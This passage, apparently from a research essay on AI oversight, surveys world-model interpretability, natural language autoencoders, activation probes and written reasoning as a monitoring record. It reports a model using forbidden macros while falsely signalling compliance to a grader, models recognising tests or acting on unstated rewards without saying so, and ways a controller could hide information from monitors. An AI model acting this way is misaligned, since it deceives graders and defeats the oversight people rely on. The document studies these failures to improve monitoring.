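The proposed method is compression. The shortest complete description of a large body of data would state each shared fact only once. If length is measured in a language people can read, such as Python, the shortest description should also define unfamiliar concepts through a chain of simple definitions. Including a neural network would make the description much longer, because every weight would add to its length. Critics object that symbolic methods have a poor record in AI. Ruthenis replies that they failed because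 it is hard to search among symbolic structures for the right one. The new process could search in some other way, as long as its result was symbolic.

An earlier essay by Ruthenis, *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, makes the related prediction that even AI systems not designed to be readable would need to store their knowledge in a consistent format. This is because a planner and many specialized habits would all have to draw on the same knowledge. Ruthenis concedes that the evidence from existing models is mixed. After researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model described the tower as being there but didn't mention it when asked about Rome.

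The argument from chunking has two weaknesses. Human chunks fit human memory, and an AI that can hold thousands of things in mind at once may use chunks too large for people to follow. People also can't explain how they recognize a face, so much of their own world model isn't symbolic even to them. Ruthenis thinks a model would be good enough if people understood it as well as they understand their own. Very short programs are often hard to read, so compressing a world model could also make it less readable. Ruthenis expects some of this and hopes practical adjustments will help. The agenda also hasn't solved a circular problem. Learning a concept requires many examples of it, but finding those examples in raw data requires already having the concept. Ruthenis had only preliminary ideas for assembling the data.

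The guaranteed-safe AI programme of Dalrymple and colleagues requires less, because its world model has to cover only the effects that bear on a safety rule. Engineers could plausibly write such a model for the controller of a single plant, but a model for an AI that acts on the internet would have to include a great deal of human society.

### Ways around the imposed variables

Labelling a variable doesn't force a system to use it. At least 56 of the spacecraft model's 64 latent numbers had no labels, and a controller that receives all 64 could rely on a second copy of the craft's height among the unlabelled ones. If the two copies disagreed in a new situation, the monitor would read a different height from the one the controller was using.

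Designers can block this route by giving the controller only the labelled part, much as IFactor gives its controller only two blocks. Even then, a labelled number can contain hidden information. For example, a tank level of 0.500 could also mean that the alarm is silent, and 0.501 that it is sounding. Rounding would remove the hidden information but lose some precision. A proof in the guaranteed-safe programme avoids the problem because it covers the AI's outputs whatever variables produced them.

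The slot experiments show how a high success rate can mislead developers about whether a model's slots work. When Nazirjonov and colleagues gave the model with smeared slots a reading of the agent's own position and an extra training task, its success rate rose from 74.7% to 85.3%, level with the model that had clean slots. They suspect that it relied on the position reading instead of learning how the objects interact.

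Another objection is that general training has often outperformed structure designed by hand. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, argues from the success of language models that world models should be trained by large-scale prediction from videos, demonstrations and robot data. If that produces much stronger systems, few developers will give it up for readability. But the two approaches can be combined. The model with clean slots was built on features from general training, and it was the most robust model in its study. In a plant, a tank level that operators can read may also be worth a small loss of efficiency.

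The need for labels is a harder limit, because developers can tie a latent number to a physical quantity only if someone can measure or calculate that quantity. Slots and IFactor's blocks form without labels, but people then have to work out what each one represents, and one may combine an arm with its shadow. Neither approach helps much with a danger that people have no concept for. Ruthenis's plan would address this by having the model define each new concept in terms of older ones, but it is unknown whether anyone can build such a model.

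### Describing activations in words

Overseers may not need fixed variables if another model can translate the activity into language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built such translators at Anthropic from two copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives one activation vector h and writes a description z. The *reconstructor* sees only z and tries to reproduce h. Training reduces the average of

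‖h − reconstructor(z)‖².

This objective doesn't require z to be true, or even readable. The experimenters therefore first trained both copies on summaries written by another model, then penalized the verbalizer for moving too far from that style. The finished reconstructors recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

The method found things that the models hadn't written down. In one training transcript, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro although its instructions forbade macros, and set a variable to indicate that it had used none. The descriptions of its activity referred to misleading a grader, which its output never mentioned. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions indicated in more than 5% of transcripts that Claude Opus 4.6 was treating the situation as a test. On seven of those ten, the model's written output never indicated this. The method also flagged two of 50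 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object that a description can identify an activation without saying what it does. The descriptions tended to mention testing less often when experimenters made test prompts more realistic, but this would also happen if the activations recorded only how artificial a prompt sounds. Similarly, if a verbalizer wrote "full" for every empty tank and "empty" for every full one, the reconstructor could learn the swap, and the reconstruction error would be just as low. The initial training on summaries makes such a swap unlikely for common concepts, but gives less protection for states that no summary described.

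Editing the descriptions gave some evidence that they capture activity the model uses. When the model was about to write a line ending in "rabbit", the experimenters changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, turned the original and edited descriptions back into vectors, and added the difference between them to the model's activity. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

Individual claims in the descriptions are unreliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report false claims about the input text at "a substantial rate", which didn't fall with more training. Broad themes were right more often than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several tokens were right more often than those that didn't. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) measured the same weakness in one released autoencoder. The test used the reconstructor to turn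 competing descriptions into vectors, then checked which vector was closer to the real activation. The right description was closer than descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons, but it was closer than a version of itself with one claim made false in only 60.2% of 35 comparisons. With a standard error of 6.7 points, that is hard to distinguish from guessing. The verbalizer wrote the "right" description, which may have contained errors of its own, so the true figure could be somewhat better. In a plant, overseers would be able to tell that an activation concerns the tank, but not whether the tank is full.

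Other activation readers answer questions directly. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on activations from Llama-3.1-8B after it had read short texts. Another model judged the answers from 0 (wrong) to 1 (right). Activation Oracle averaged 0.42 and LatentQA 0.48. A new method, which first reconstructs the text and then has a separate model answer from the reconstruction, scored 0.61. It had been rewarded in training for high scores from the same judge, which may have inflated its result, and 28% of its reconstructions were highly repetitive.

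Recovering the input is also of limited use to overseers who already have it. A better test is whether a reader can find something that the text leaves out. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested models trained to conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow", using prompts that contained none of these words. The verbalizers' descriptions included the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions. The verbalizers had been trained on the original models, so this result also shows that they worked on slightly altered copies. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues likewise found in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) that autoencoders carry over to lightly retrained models. However, the autoencoders were worse than the best specialized methods at detecting models whose narrow training had made them broadly misaligned.

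These readers don't require a variable to be separate or to have a simple readout that is the same in every context. An autoencoder also doesn't need anyone to choose the variable beforehand. The information must still be present and expressible in familiar words, and only an intervention can show that the model uses it. But overseers have to trust a translator as complicated as the model it reads. Each description also takes about 500 tokens, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

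### Predicting a mistake without reading the situation

An overseer could also watch for signs that the model is handling a situation badly, without examining the situation itself. In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) wrote physics problems in sets of four that differ only in an irrelevant detail, and used a symbolic solver to confirm that the detail couldn't affect the answer. One problem asks for the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s and also gives the floor area of the laboratory. Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly (36 joules) whatever the area, but the probability it assigned to the right answer fell by a factor of about 2.8 when the area changed from 10 m² to 80 m². The study counted the model as sensitive to the irrelevant detail if the probability fell by a factor of at least about 1.65, which happened in half of the 140 sets.

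A linear probe on the model's activity predicted this sensitivity before the model began to answer. Given one sensitive set and one stable set, it ranked the sensitive one higher 76% of the time. A classifier that used only the model's uncertainty about its next token scored 73%, too close to show that the probe was better. A classifier that used the model's written reasoning scored 60%. On 15 new sets, the probe scored 82%. That fell to between 67% and 69% when the comparison was limited to problems with the same kind of irrelevant detail, so part of the probe's success came from recognizing the kind of problem.

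For a plant, such a warning could trigger a switch to a simpler control system whenever a decision seems to depend on something irrelevant. The monitor would need only a decodable sign that the model is going wrong, so the tank's level would not have to be decodable, separate or familiar. The overseer must still trust that future failures will resemble the labelled ones, and the warning doesn't identify what is wrong with the plant. The solver could prove that floor area doesn't affect kinetic energy, but in an unfamiliar domain nobody may know which details are irrelevant, so labels may be unavailable here too.

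### Written reasoning as a record

Models that reason in writing already keep some of their state outside the network, in text that an overseer can read without a probe. This text has to use familiar terms, unlike the network's internal activity, which can be organized in any way.

The overseer must then trust that the text is complete and that the model acts on it. Mishra and colleagues cite several studies in which written reasoning left out what had driven the answer, including in models trained specifically to reason. The macro case is an example, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues produced a simpler one by asking Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number while its instructions revealed that a scoring rule rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The behaviour was sensitive to small changes in the set-up, but it shows that a model can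 act on a fact it doesn't write down. Šekrst and Geld see the same flaw in written reasoning and in autoencoders. In both, they argue, training produces text that accompanies a process, and people mistake it for a report on that process.

Designers could make a model depend more on its written record. Suppose they wiped a plant controller's memory every minute, leaving it only its last note and the current sensor readings. It could then act on a past event that the sensors don't show, such as a tank being drained, only if that note recorded the event. An overseer could also change "drained" to "full" in the note and check whether the controller's next action changes. Such a controller would lose anything it failed to write down, and it could still hide information in its choice of words. The design also works only for information the controller has to remember, since it can use whatever it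 works out from the current readings without writing it down.

A model's written output and the autoencoder's descriptions can't replace each other. In a test that gave Claude Opus 4.6 an opportunity for blackmail, its written output mentioned being tested more often than the descriptions did. The experimenters sampled only 50 tokens from each long response, but even the descriptions of tokens right next to a remark about being tested didn't mention a test.
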